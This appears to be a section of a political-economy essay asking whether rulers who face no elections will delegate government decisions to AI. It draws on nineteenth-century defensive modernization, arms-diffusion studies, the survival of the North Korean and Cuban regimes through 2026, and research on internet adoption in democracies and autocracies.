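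Of the technologies Milner and Solstad study, cash machines are perhaps the closest to delegation, since they decide whether to pay out, as bank clerks once did. Milner and Solstad treat cash machines and televisions as the two technologies least likely to help in a conflict with another state. When they drop both, the relationship between rivalry and adoption becomes about 20% stronger. This fits their idea that rivalry favours technologies that make a country harder to coerce. It gives little support to the view that foreign threats lead states to automate administrative work such as licensing, but this is thin evidence, because it is a single comparison that groups cash machines with televisions.

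### Two rivals or many

Officials in the two leading AI powers already speak of AI in terms of rivalry. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and the plan included steps to speed up the use of AI in federal agencies and the armed forces. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China had to recognise the gaps in its AI technology and redouble its efforts, including its efforts to use AI. Stalin reasoned similarly in 1931, when he said that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up. These statements are weaker evidence that rivalry speeds adoption than they seem, because officials who want money for AI for any reason benefit from mentioning a rival. The American and Chinese statements also call for using AI, which a government can do while people keep making the decisions.

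By Milner and Solstad's measure, a world dominated by two very powerful states is not very competitive. Their series ends in 2008, but their formula can be applied to other distributions of power. The table does this for hypothetical worlds of 195 states, in which all but the leading states share the remaining power equally.

| Distribution of power | Concentration score |
|---|---|
| Five states with 12% each | 0.26 |
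| Two states with 20% each | 0.28 |
| Two states with 30% each | 0.42 |

If China and the United States each held a fifth of the world's power, the score would be 0.28, the average in their main test. If each held 30%, the score would match its highest level in two centuries, and under their theory we would expect slow adoption in most countries. They argue that when a few states are far ahead, the others have less to gain from trying to catch up, and that two superpowers that stand by their allies make the world more predictable for everyone else. A small autocracy under Chinese or American protection might then feel less pressure to modernise than it would among six rival powers.

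The argument applies less to the two largest powers. Each faces an adversary nearly as strong as itself, and in the model extra strength is worth most between near equals. The index also leaves out computing power and includes steel and soldiers, which may matter less in a contest over AI.

A concentrated system can also slow the spread of technology by limiting its supply. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep nuclear technology from other countries. Milner and Solstad expect such restrictions to matter most for cutting-edge technology, and they give chipmaking machines as an example of where their theory may apply less well. The states that make the chips may refuse to sell them even to a ruler who is frightened enough to want AI in every ministry.

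## Reforms forced on autocracies by military defeat

In the nineteenth century, the rulers of Russia, Japan, the Ottoman Empire and Qing China learned how weak their states had become when foreign powers defeated or threatened them. None of them faced a national election, yet all four governments eventually copied part of what had made their enemies strong. Reform from above to match a threatening foreign power is called defensive modernization. The four cases roughly show how long a ruler can put off such reforms and how much control he can keep once they begin.

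| State | Defeat or threat | First reforms | Wider reforms | What happened to the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Crimean War, lost in 1856 | Freeing of the serfs, 1861 (5 years) | Military service for all classes, 1874 (18 years) | Revolutionaries killed Alexander II in 1881; his dynasty lasted until 1917 |
| Japan | American warships, 1853 | A modern navy, begun by the 1860s (under 10 years) | New land tax, schools and conscription, 1871–73 (18 to 20 years) | Rival lords overthrew the shogun in 1868 |
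| Ottoman Empire | War with Russia, lost in 1792 | New Order, 1792–93 (about a year) | End of the Janissaries, 1826 (34 years); Tanzimat, from 1839 (47 years) | Opponents deposed Selim III in 1807; Mahmud II died in power in 1839 |
| Qing China | First Opium War, lost in 1842 | Arsenals and shipyards, from 1861 (19 years) | New Policies, 1901 (59 years) | The dynasty fell in 1912 |

The years in brackets run from the event in the second column, so choosing a different event would change them. If China's count started in 1860, when British and French troops entered Beijing, its first reforms would come after one year instead of 19.

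### Russia after the Crimean War

Nicholas I, who ruled Russia from 1825 to 1855, distrusted industry. His finance minister, Count Kankrin, turned down railway proposals because railways encouraged "frequent and useless travel, thus fostering the restless spirit of our age". Acemoglu and Robinson count only one new railway line in his reign, but they leave out a short one from St Petersburg to the tsar's palace at Tsarskoe Selo.

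Nicholas died during the Crimean War, which Russia lost to Britain, France and the Ottomans. His son Alexander II built railways on a large scale and set up Western-style courts. From 1861 he also freed almost 50 million serfs, according to Macmillan's *Reform in Russia*. The historian David Moon doubts that any single cause explains the emancipation, but thinks the defeat finally convinced the tsar.

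One of Alexander's reasons to free the serfs was military. A state that trains many men briefly and sends them home can call up a large reserve in wartime. *The Administrative and Social Reforms of Russia's Military, 1861-1874* (Anderson 2010) cites historians who say that Dmitrii Miliutin, the tsar's reforming war minister, believed serfdom kept Russia from doing this. Unlike buying rifles, building a trained reserve required Alexander to change the social order.

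Even so, the army, which had lost the war, changed later than much of the rest of the government. According to *Reform in the Russian Army, 1856–1861* (1984), Alexander made Miliutin war minister only in November 1861, more than six and a half years after coming to the throne, when most other parts of the government had already begun preparing reforms. Miliutin did not get his law on military service until 1874. It drew conscripts by lottery from every social class and shortened their time in the ranks. Anderson describes a long fight with nobles and officers who saw his reforms as a threat to their privileges.

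Alexander kept lawmaking to himself. In February 1881 he approved a plan by his minister Loris-Melikov that would have let elected representatives advise on legislation. Simpson and Jones record that the People's Will, a revolutionary group, killed him on 1 March. His grandson Nicholas II conceded an elected parliament only in 1905, 49 years after the Crimean War ended, during a revolution and just after losing a war to Japan.

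### Japan after Perry's ships

The shogun, Japan's military ruler, had much less control over his country than the tsar. *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) explains that he governed only 15% of it directly. Some 260 lords governed the rest, with their own armies, taxes and laws. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with a squadron of American warships and demanded that Japan open to foreigners or risk war. The shogun gave in. His government then started a modern navy and approved a first railway, but left the lords' domains in place.

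Satsuma and Choshu, two strong southern domains, chose to fight the foreigners, and Western warships shelled both in the 1860s. They and two other domains overthrew the shogun in 1868. Their leaders had campaigned against the West, but once in power they copied it more thoroughly than the shogun had. They turned the domains into prefectures, disarmed the samurai (hereditary warriors), and introduced public schools and conscription.

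Peasants revolted in 1873 and 1874. Some had heard that the government was drawing people's blood and sending it along the telegraph wires to foreigners who drank it. The government crushed these revolts, and in 1877 it defeated the last samurai rebellion.

Acemoglu and Robinson quote a historian who thinks either side in the civil war would probably have followed similar policies. If he is right, the foreign threat made reform likely whoever won, and the shogun lost the chance to lead it because he was weak at home. The new rulers were just as careful to keep control. They adopted a Prussian-style constitution that looked representative but reserved most of the upper house for the elite, and they left much of industry to a few wealthy families who worked closely with the government.

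### The Ottoman sultans and the Janissaries

Sultan Selim III lost his throne for reforming promptly. In 1792 and 1793 he issued the New Order, a set of military, fiscal and economic regulations, mainly because he feared Russia. A better army required more tax revenue, and raising it required changes that threatened powerful groups, including the religious judges, the big landholders and the Janissaries, an infantry corps that had long blocked change. In 1807 these groups deposed him, and a ruling from the chief religious judge gave the coup legal cover.

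Mahmud II resumed the reforms in 1826, after further defeats, and destroyed the Janissaries. He could not build a European-style army while this armed corps in his capital was ready to overthrow him, although he could buy European guns at any time. The Tanzimat ("reorganisation") began in 1839, a few months after an Egyptian army beat the Ottomans at Nezib. Its first edict promised security of life and property, regular taxes and fairer conscription.

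Later sultans were no safer, and they guarded their authority closely. Ministers and officers deposed Sultan Abdülaziz in 1876, and the empire adopted a constitution with an elected parliament that year. Abdülhamid II closed the parliament in 1878 and ruled without it for 30 years.

### China up to its defeat by Japan

The Daoguang emperor, who lost the First Opium War, ruled for another eight years and died in office. His successors faced the consequences of his inaction. The Taiping Rebellion, a huge peasant uprising, began in 1850, and Britain and France defeated China again in 1860. The Self-Strengthening Movement began the next year, and officials built arsenals, shipyards and steel mills and opened military academies and foreign-language schools.

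Koyama and colleagues judge that the programme was largely confined to Western weapons and military technology. Conservative officials called the reformers traitors, and many ordinary people were suspicious. In 1877, amid local unrest, the authorities tore up China's first working railway, which was 14.5 kilometres long.

The court also had to decide how far to trust its governors. It had let them raise armies and collect new taxes to defeat the Taiping rebels, and afterwards they led the most important reforms. But it didn't let them create new administrative bodies without its approval, and it quietly encouraged scholars to attack governors who grew too prominent. In 1870 it sent Zeng Guofan, the most famous of them, to investigate a massacre of Christians in Tianjin, and then failed to defend him when conservatives called him a traitor. His colleague Li Hongzhang wrote privately that when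 he looked in the mirror he saw a man in grave danger.

China lost the war with Japan that began in 1894, even though its fleet included two battleships larger than any Japanese ship. The court did not announce reforms on the Japanese model, including provincial assemblies, until 1901, after another foreign invasion. When soldiers of the court's new Western-style army mutinied at Wuchang in 1911, the assemblies took the opportunity to declare independence, and the dynasty fell within months. Sharing power had brought the court down, as it had long feared.

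### Insulation or size

Of the four rulers, the Qing emperor waited longest. Koyama and colleagues explain this by the size of his country rather than by how insulated he was. In their model, a country is a line with an enemy at each end. The government builds military strength at a base, and that strength falls by β with each unit of distance from the base. The cost of strength M rises with M².

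Suppose, with invented numbers, that each enemy has strength 10, that β = 1, and that the defenders must hold the border itself. In a country 4 units long, one government in the middle needs a strength of 12 to have 10 left at each border, and this costs it 144. Two governments, one at each border, need 10 each and pay 200 together. In a country 20 units long, the single government needs 20 and pays 400, while the two governments still pay 200 together.

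The same enemies therefore push a small country to unite and a large one to give its regions more power. Japan's lords gained by pooling their resources. The Qing faced Russia on land in the north and Western navies along the southern coast, and wavered between strengthening the central government and relying on the provinces. Comparing two countries cannot show whether size or insulation mattered more, because China was far larger than Japan and its emperor had a firmer hold on his officials than the shogun had on his lords.

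These rulers were also poorly insulated, if insulation means safety. Acemoglu and Robinson note that opponents often deposed or beheaded Ottoman sultans, and that the Qing were Manchu conquerors who lacked legitimacy among the Han majority and faced constant unrest. Both were therefore close to the half-secure ruler in the blocking model.

The four cases are also famous partly because the rulers reformed, which makes them a biased sample. Pseudoerasmus (2014), in *State Capacity & the Sino-Japanese Divergence*, lists other self-conscious modernisers, including Egypt's Sa'id Pasha and Iran's Reza Shah, and argues that only Japan managed both to remake its institutions and to keep its economy growing. Korea and Vietnam lost their independence. The sample also omits autocrats whom nobody attacked and those who lost a war, changed nothing and stayed in power. Because it leaves out rulers who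 never reformed, the delays in the table probably understate the typical wait. The cases show that defeat can force change on a ruler who faces no election, but not how often it does.

### Importing weapons without the institutions

The Qing court wanted foreign weapons without foreign institutions, a combination that twentieth-century autocrats achieved much more easily. *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) traced the spread of 29 military technologies, from muskets to combat helicopters, through all independent countries between 1820 and 2010. Weapons spread from the West much faster than economic development did. According to Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development* (2024), the poorest countries in 2010 had lower incomes per person than the richest had in 1820, but they had adopted as many of the technologies as the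 rich countries had by the 1960s.

Hariri and Wingender argue in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that early modern European rulers needed very large armies of musketeers. To raise and pay for them, rulers built bureaucracies and gave their subjects representation in return for taxes and conscripts. Tanks and aircraft do far more damage per soldier and per dollar, so later rulers could defend themselves with fewer men and less tax, and had less reason to bargain with their subjects. Economists and political scientists call it partial modernization when a state adopts new tools but leaves its institutions unchanged.

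Imported weapons also helped rulers against their own people. Hariri and Wingender compared autocracies whose arms were more advanced than the median autocracy's with those whose arms were less advanced, after adjusting for income. In the less advanced group, the start of a mass resistance movement raised the chance of democratization a year later by about 15 percentage points. In the more advanced group, the effect was small in the first year and close to zero after that.

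Strong autocrats might buy more weapons, so this comparison can't show that weapons kept them in power. A ruler has little influence over his neighbours' arsenals, so Hariri and Wingender predicted each country's arms from what other countries had adopted, giving nearer countries more weight. With this method, they estimated that autocracies with the most advanced arms were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become democratic in a given year than those with the least advanced.

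Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reran the analysis. The main results held when they gave newer weapons more weight and when they left out each country, decade or region in turn. They were less sure about the method's central assumption, that neighbours' weapons affect democracy only through a country's own weapons. They found that the predicted arms were also related to income, trade and war, any of which might affect democracy directly. This casts only modest doubt on the assumption, because they could run only a simplified version of the check.

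Advanced arms made every kind of regime change less likely except military coups, since rulers still depend on the soldiers who operate the weapons.

In a later study of the same weapons, *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression*, Hariri and Wingender (2025) compared each country with itself at other times. They found that a country adopted a new weapon about two and a half years sooner if it was at war within ten years of the invention, and about three years sooner if a neighbour adopted it in that time. The war figure may partly reflect rulers buying weapons because they were already planning a war. Democracies adopted about four and a half years earlier than autocracies, but after adjustment for wealth, war, neighbours and material strength, the gap fell to just over one year and was not statistically significant. Rulers who didn't face elections therefore seem to have been only a little slower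 to buy guns, if at all.

States also bought new weapons quickly. Prussia's breech-loading rifle proved effective in wars in 1864 and 1866, and by 1870 only a few states lacked a breech-loader. By contrast, Russia took 18 years to change who served in its army, and China took 59 to attempt wide reform.

### Whether AI could take the last word from a ruler

If AI resembles these weapons, insulated rulers will adopt it soon after their rivals do, but delegate few decisions to it for decades. Rulers in all four states imported guns, foreign-trained officers and eventually railways, and kept deciding how to use them, since owning rifles did not require a ruler to share decisions.

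An AI system that ranks permit applications or drafts a budget does work that the ruler's officials used to do, so the Qing governors are a closer parallel than the rifles. The court needed Zeng's judgement and could not match it, but it kept control because it could replace him and because thousands of educated men were able and eager to find fault with his work. This control also made its ablest officials work in fear and slowed its reforms.

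A ruler could supervise AI in much the same way, by keeping officials who know the work and using a second system to check the first. He would lose that ability if he dismissed the officials to save money, or if every ministry came to depend on the same supplier. The supplier may also be foreign. In 1870 Miliutin complained about having to buy rifles abroad, and wrote that "Russia is not Egypt or the papal domains". Unlike a rifle, a rented AI system may stop working after a quarrel with its supplier. A ruler who must keep the supplier's goodwill gives up some freedom even if his officials check every decision.

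War could also force a ruler to give up the final say if the enemy gained its advantage by letting AI decide and his own state was losing because of human review. The nearest historical parallel is 1895, when Japan beat China with institutions that the Qing had declined to copy. The court tried to copy them only after six more years and another invasion.

It would be hard to tell whether a rival's use of AI had caused such a defeat. A rival that let AI decide would probably also have more computing power, better data and better-trained staff, and the beaten ruler could blame any of these first. Some Qing officials argued for decades that China needed only guns from the West, and each defeat before 1895 could be blamed on too few ships or a bad general. A modern autocrat who loses a war could likewise buy more chips, dismiss a minister and leave the four offices that handle factory permits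 unchanged.

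## Technological stagnation and regime survival in North Korea and Cuba

A ruler may ignore warnings and still stay in power for life. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and the movement Fidel Castro led to power in 1959 still governs Cuba. Neither country allows competitive elections. Both fell far behind their neighbours in technology, yet their governments outlived those of the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which were richer and had far more industry. A closed regime that can survive for decades without modern factories or a reliable power supply may also survive without delegating decisions such as factory permits to AI.

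Foreign governments kept expecting the North Korean regime to fall. Byman and Lind write in *Pyongyang's Survival Strategy* (2010) that in 1997 a team of American officials and outside experts expected it to fall within five years. In 1994, some Clinton administration officials had reportedly agreed to support building nuclear power reactors for North Korea because they assumed the regime would collapse before Washington had to keep the promise.

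### Output, oil and internet access

North Korea publishes almost no economic statistics, so foreigners must estimate its output. The North Korean figures below come from Byman and Lind and are now old. Infobae's *Cuba enfrentará una contracción del 10.3% del PIB* (2026) reports growth figures for Cuba from the United Nations' economic commission for Latin America (ECLAC).

| | North Korea | Cuba |
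|---|---|---|
| Output | About $20 billion, or roughly $800 a person (2010) | Down 1.9% in 2023, 1.1% in 2024 and 3.8% in 2025; forecast for 2026: down 10.3% |
| Imported oil | About 50,000 tons a month from China (2010) | One large tanker with 100,000 tons, December 2025 to mid-May 2026 |
| Internet access | A few closely watched members of the elite (2010) | Mobile internet since 2018, with partial shutdowns during protests |

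A research centre at the University of Havana estimates that Cuba's economy shrank by 5% in 2025 and by more than 15% since 2020, according to ABC Color's *La economía cubana cayó un 5 % en 2025* (2026). These estimates are gloomier than the UN's.

The two oil figures are nearly the same per person, at about ten kilograms over five months. Cuba also pumps some of its own crude, but the shortage still crippled it because it burns oil to make most of its electricity. North Korea relies mainly on coal and hydropower. It also had less to lose from another cutoff because it had already lost its subsidised Soviet oil in the 1990s, a decade in which famine killed upwards of a million people.

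### How the Kims kept power

Byman and Lind asked what protects a dictator from popular revolt and coups. The Kims guarded against revolt with social policies that stop rival groups from forming, with control of information, and with force. They guarded against coups with rewards for the elite, money from foreign governments, and armed forces that watch one another.

North Korea's ruling party creates and monitors every organisation, so no church or student club can grow into an opposition. Radios and televisions receive only state channels, and inspectors search homes for altered sets. An official watches each neighbourhood group of 30 to 50 families. In 2010 the regime held perhaps 200,000 people in political prison camps, and it often punished a suspect's relatives as well.

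Kim Jong-il, who ruled from 1994 to 2011, needed the support of between 200 and 5,000 people, mostly generals, party officials and senior bureaucrats. He gave them good housing, imported cars and jobs in trading companies that earned foreign currency. Spending $100,000 a year on each of 5,000 people, for example, would cost $500 million, or 2.5% of a $20 billion economy, which he could find even in a very bad year. During the famine, the regime sent the largest rations to the capital, where the favoured class lived, and most of the deaths occurred in rural counties that foreign aid workers could not enter. The historian Andrei Lankov, whom Byman and Lind quote, wrote that the farmers "did not rebel."

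A Guard Command of about 50,000 men, with its own tanks and aircraft, protected Kim from the regular army, and a separate corps of about 70,000 defended the capital. Several security agencies reported to him through separate channels, so no single chief could hide a plot. Such coup-proofing weakens an army. Byman and Lind expected North Korean troops to fight badly because Kim chose commanders for loyalty and kept the services from talking to one another.

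Nuclear weapons make up for that weakness. Byman and Lind treat them as a support for several of the regime's tools rather than as a separate one. They give a hungry army a weapon that South Korea's army lacks, and by 2010 the threat they posed had helped North Korea extract more than $6 billion in aid from South Korea, the United States, China and Japan. They also deter invasion, so Kim could leave the rest of his forces backward.

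In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a dangerous neighbour makes the half-secure ruler accept a technology he refuses in peacetime. If he then acquires a deterrent that reduces the danger (φδ) from 1.5 to 1, his chance of invasion falls to zero whatever he does, and he refuses the technology again. A nuclear deterrent can therefore substitute for modernisation, and a ruler who fears his own subjects may prefer it because it doesn't create rich factory owners who could threaten him.

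### Regimes that used the same tools and fell

Anyone who studies only North Korea and Cuba will overrate how much their shared methods helped them survive. Greitens (2024), in *Why North Korea Survives*, counts North Korea among the few regimes that survived both the collapse of communism and the later waves of democratisation.

Byman and Lind raise a related objection to their own argument. Perhaps only strong regimes can run informers and parallel armies, so these tools are signs of strength rather than its cause. They concede that the point has merit, but reply that informers plainly make revolts harder to organise. Every dictator knows this, they argue, so the only ones who do without such tools are too weak to build them.

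Events since publication have tested their argument. They supported it with evidence from the Middle East and North Africa, but within 18 months the rulers of Tunisia, Egypt and Libya had fallen. Bashar al-Assad of Syria, whose family's long rule they credited to harsh repression, fled in December 2024. The monarchies of Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia are still in place. The two scholars were, if anything, too cautious about North Korea. They warned that the regime might collapse if Kim Jong-il died before he had prepared an heir. He died in December 2011, little more than a year after his son Kim Jong Un first appeared in public as a leader, and the son took over.

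Looser control may explain why some of Eastern Europe's communist governments fell, but Romania's and Albania's fell after loosening very little. The political scientist Mark Thompson, on whom Byman and Lind draw, argues that the region's communist states had become more modern and more open to the outside world and no longer punished dissent with mass killing, which left room for an opposition to organise. On his account, their wealth and technology did not save them and may have hurt them. But Nicolae Ceaușescu ruled Romania with a secret police and a personality cult much like the Kims' until his army changed sides in December 1989. Albania's communists broke with Yugoslavia, the Soviet Union and finally China, sealed the country, and lost power in 1992. Pol Pot closed Cambodia more completely than either, and the Vietnamese army removed him after less than four years.

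None of these closed regimes had nuclear weapons. Romania had a patron, but by 1989 the Soviet leadership had no wish to rescue it.

### Weapons that did not stagnate

North Korea's technological backwardness is selective. It tested nuclear devices six times between 2006 and 2017, and in 2017 it first launched missiles that could reach the American mainland. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. If the FBI is right, that one theft was worth about 7% of North Korea's estimated economic output in 2010.

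Kim Jong Un has repeatedly called for military AI. He ordered mass production of drones in November 2024, watched tests of AI-equipped drones, and in September 2025 called AI a top priority in modernising his weapons, according to *Kim Jong-un pokazao novo oružje i poslao jasnu poruku*, a Croatian article in Dalmacija Danas relaying Reuters and the state news agency KCNA. In September 2026 he spent three days inspecting munitions factories and asked for wider use of AI in offensive and defensive weapons, according to a dispatch from the Japanese agency Kyodo, carried by a Bulgarian news site as *И Северна Корея ще внедри изкуствен интелект в оръжейната си промишленост*. At an exhibition the next month he demanded "absolute superiority" in drones.

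Most of what outsiders know of these orders comes from KCNA, and Kim has good reason to exaggerate. Byman and Lind's account of nuclear weapons applies to drones too, since impressive weapons please the army and let the regime demand more in negotiations. Outside assessments are more skeptical. Gândul's *Schimbare majoră de strategie la Phenian* (2026), a Romanian report on the exhibition, considers it unlikely that North Korea can produce advanced stealth drones with AI, because such drones need high-performance chips. Sanctions force the country to get electronics through smugglers or from Russia and China.

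Delegation comes up in one area, military drones. According to Gândul, Kim wants them to operate on the battlefield with a high degree of autonomy, which puts them near the end of the scale where the system acts without human review. Some of the small drones on display seemed to trail a fibre-optic cable, a method both sides use in Ukraine. The cable resists jamming and keeps a human pilot in control. An army facing heavy jamming can either use cable or let the drone choose for itself, so military rivalry does create pressure to delegate here. Dalmacija Danas cites a South Korean estimate that more than 16,000 North Korean soldiers went to Russia to help in the war, so some of Kim's officers have probably seen the jamming problem.

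Kim's demands concern weapons, so they pose little threat to civilian officials such as licensing clerks in Pyongyang. He has also kept the decision to use nuclear weapons to himself, except that a 2022 law provides for an automatic strike if an enemy attacks his command. He seems to be trying to modernize his weapons without changing how he governs, as the Qing court tried to do with rifles and battleships, but he also has nuclear weapons to deter invaders.

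### Venezuela, where the shield failed

A state that falls behind rarely disappears today. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975, but when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a US-led coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months. Because most governments accept existing borders, a poor and badly run country can remain a recognized state indefinitely.

This protects the state but not its ruler. Foreign armies removed the Taliban in 2001 and Saddam Hussein in 2003 without abolishing Afghanistan or Iraq. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas that lasted about two and a half hours, and took him to the United States for prosecution. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and Washington gained control over much of her government's finances and foreign policy. Venezuela is still a state, with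 many of the same officials in charge. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, suggests that the raid may even have given regime insiders a chance to gain independence and influence.

Maduro had little to fear from elections and seemed as insulated as most autocrats. He had Russian weapons, Chinese loans and Cuban guards, but none of his patrons went to war for him. A more modern government would almost certainly not have saved him, because the American economy is hundreds of times the size of Venezuela's. In Acemoglu and Robinson's formula, with a size ratio of 300 and the threat at full strength (φ = 1), a 20% gain in output raises the ruler's chance of escaping only from 0.33% to 0.40%. Against an enemy that large, a small state does better to prepare to inflict heavy losses on an invader than to speed up its ministries.

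Events in 2026 give Kim some reason to think that nuclear weapons protect his regime, though the evidence is weaker than it seems. The United States has used force against Venezuela and Iran and has threatened Cuba, none of which has nuclear weapons, but it has not targeted North Korea, which has them. However, Washington also left North Korea alone before its first nuclear test in 2006, when North Korean artillery already threatened Seoul and China was already an ally. Byman and Lind also describe the neighbours' fears that a collapse would bring refugees, loose nuclear weapons and a clash between American and Chinese troops. These fears give the neighbours a reason to keep paying to support the regime.

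### Cuba without its patron

Cuba has no nuclear weapons, and it has now lost two patrons. The Soviet Union subsidised it until 1991, and Venezuela began sending cheap oil in 2000. In return, Cuba sent Venezuela doctors, advisers and security staff. The raid on Caracas killed 32 Cuban soldiers and security officers.

Oil from Venezuela stopped that month. President Trump then threatened tariffs on any country that shipped fuel to Cuba, and Mexico stopped its shipments too, according to Republic World's *Cuba Has Run Out Of Diesel And Fuel Oil* (2026). By May the energy minister was saying that Cuba had no diesel or fuel oil left, and many districts of Havana went without power for 20 to 22 hours a day. The national grid had collapsed at least six times by mid-September, according to CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again* (2026), and eight times by mid-October, according to The Rio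 Times' *Cuba Energy Crisis Explained* (2026). Infobae's *El desplome de Cuba lastra el avance de la región caribeña* (2026) reports that some provinces had blackouts of more than 90 hours and that Cuba received only about a third as many foreign visitors between January and August as a year earlier.

The government nevertheless survived. Carlos Alzugaray, a retired Cuban diplomat, says in a late November 2026 El País interview (*Carlos Alzugaray, exdiplomático cubano*) that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio had expected the regime to fall after Maduro did, and turned to negotiation when it didn't. By his account, Washington offered to let the Castro family leave for Moscow with its money and asked President Miguel Díaz-Canel to resign, but both refused. Alzugaray is not a neutral witness, having served the revolution since 1961, but he thinks Díaz-Canel will not last once Raúl Castro, Fidel's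 95-year-old brother, is dead.

Emigration is probably one reason the Cuban regime has lasted. Demographers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *It's the people who are suffering* (2026) estimate that Cuba's population fell by a quarter in four years, as birth rates dropped and people emigrated. More than 850,000 Cubans went to the United States between 2021 and 2023 alone. People who might have protested in Cuba now work in the United States, and many send money home. Persuasion's *Why North Korea Survives*, a version of Greitens's essay, explains that North Korea instead lets almost nobody leave and campaigns against those who escape, because exiles could organise an opposition abroad. Either policy can protect a regime, but Cuba's shrinks its workforce.

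The security services have also stayed loyal. Cubans have protested against blackouts and food shortages since 2024, including in the central city of Morón in March 2026, but no protest has yet grown into a revolt. Rights advocates count more than 1,300 political prisoners. Officers also have property to protect, because the military's holding company, Gaesa, controls about 40% of the economy, according to independent estimates cited by El País.

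Under outside pressure, the Cuban government adopted 176 reforms in June 2026 to decentralise and liberalise the economy, after years of putting off such measures. The Havana economists cited by ABC Color warn that the main risk is that officials will not carry out the reforms as designed. Kaire expects the reforms to make the regime harsher, because powerful party and army insiders fear new competitors and the leader will crack down on opponents to reassure them. He developed this theory from cases such as Mexico and Malaysia, and about half of all autocracies that opened their economies followed that path, so it is only a reasonable guess for Cuba.

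As of 24 November 2026, Díaz-Canel was still in office and talks with Washington had stalled, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Ask Cuba to Free 200+ Prisoners* (2026). A month earlier, Trump had told a rally that "we'll take care of Cuba on our way back from Iran". Any account of the Cuban regime as a survivor may soon need revising.

### Losing influence without losing power

Cuba once had a lot of influence for its size, and in the 1980s it kept tens of thousands of soldiers in Angola. Today it ranks last of 14 countries in The Rio Times' index of power in Latin America. 14ymedio's *Con las minas de níquel paralizadas, las exportaciones de Cuba caerán* (2026) cites an ECLAC forecast that Cuba will export $1.4 billion of goods in 2026, not far above Haiti's $1.1 billion. North Korea's arsenal gives it more influence than its economic output would, but mostly as a danger for other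 countries to manage. Together, Cuba and North Korea have about 0.4% of the world's people.

Hendrycks and Kulveit both expect institutions that resist AI to lose out to those that accept it. If that means their rulers will fall, the survival of the Cuban and North Korean regimes despite technological stagnation is good evidence against this prediction, at least over decades. But both countries fit the prediction if it means that the rulers' choices will count for less and less. If a few poor regimes kept human clerks while every large economy let AI systems decide, AI systems would still largely run the world.

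A ruler who cares only about staying in power can accept that bargain, and the Kims apparently have. But losing influence abroad can also mean losing control at home. Cuba's leaders keep the formal right to run their economy, yet in 2026 Washington's decisions about fuel largely determined how long the lights stayed on in Havana. *Trump muses over ‘taking Cuba’ as island's power grid collapses* (Oppmann and Rios, 2026) quotes the American president saying of the island, "I think I can do anything I want with it." If Pyongyang builds its AI drones, it will depend in the same way on whoever sells or smuggles it the chips.

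Neither North Korea nor Cuba has really had the option of delegating government work to AI. A ministry with two hours of electricity a day could not let an AI system handle its permits even if it wanted to, and sanctions keep North Korea from getting the necessary hardware. Both governments have survived with slow administration, but nobody knows whether they would have kept it if they could have afforded a faster one.

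## How fast democracies and autocracies adopt new technologies

Most autocracies are richer and less isolated than North Korea and Cuba, and can buy computers, software and foreign expertise. Comparing them with democracies can therefore show whether rulers without elections usually adopt new technology more slowly. Researchers have made this comparison many times, with different results.

### The internet's first decade

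In *The Digital Divide*, Milner (2006) asked why the internet had spread so unevenly. Her explanation is close to the sceptic's argument. Autocrats tend to hold power longer than elected leaders and suffer less when the economy does badly, so they can more easily forgo growth. They had a reason to do so with the internet, because citizens could use it to read uncensored news and organise against the government.

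Autocrats had ways to slow the spread of the internet that most elected governments could not use without violating civil rights. Jordan taxed internet access heavily and told its telephone monopoly to keep prices high. Around 2000, fewer than 30,000 Jordanians were online. Cuba allowed access only through a few public institutions. Even an autocrat who wanted the internet had trouble attracting private investors, because he couldn't credibly promise not to restrict it later.

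Milner's data cover 184 countries from 1991 to 2001. In 2000, democracies were ahead at every level of income.

| Countries in 2000 | Population online, democracies | Population online, autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Middle income | 6% | 2% |
| High income | Nearly 30% | 17% |
| All | 12% | 2% |

Democracies differ from autocracies in many ways besides elections, so Milner also followed each country over time. She tested whether a country had more internet users per person in the year after it became more democratic, allowing for its income, population and urbanisation. Some versions also allowed for telephone lines or the internet's spread elsewhere. She measured democracy mainly on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for a complete autocracy to 10 for a full democracy. Each extra point was associated with about 3% more users, so a country that rose 15 points,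 from −7 to 8, would have about 56% more (1.03^15 ≈ 1.56). A yes-or-no measure of democracy gives almost the same result, 54%.

That is a short delay given how fast the internet was growing. In her estimate with a time trend, users per person grew by about 59% a year in all countries, so 15 points of democracy equaled about 15 months of growth. Hariri and Wingender's adjusted gap for weapons was similar. The unadjusted gap of 12% against 2% would equal almost four years of growth.

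These figures have two weaknesses. They count people with access to the internet, whether or not they used it, and they cover only the start of its spread. In 2000, 73 of the 184 countries still had less than 1% of their people online.

Internet access may also make countries more democratic. *The Democratic Effects of the Internet, 1994 to 2003* examined 152 countries and found that wider internet access predicted more democratic government, especially in developed countries. Milner reduced the risk of confusing cause and effect by comparing each year's internet use with the previous year's regime. But a government that is relaxing its control might open the internet before it holds the elections that raise its Polity score. The comparison would then attribute to elections a change that began earlier.

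### How autocracies caught up

*Internet diffusion and regime type* (Stier 2017) compared countries separately in each year from 1996 to 2013 and found that democracies' early lead in internet use did not last. By 2013, democracies and autocracies did not differ significantly, and monarchies had more internet use than democracies. Stier argued that democracies would start faster because they are better at innovation, and that autocracies would catch up once the economic benefits outweighed the risk of democratization.

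Milner and Stier could both be right, because new technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as nearly everyone has them. Suppose that internet use in every country eventually reaches 90%, but that autocracies run five years behind democracies. With invented but plausible growth rates, the two groups would look like this:

| Year | Democracies | Autocracies | Gap in percentage points |
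|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 15% | 2% | 13 |
| 2006 | 62% | 21% | 41 |
| 2013 | 88% | 75% | 13 |
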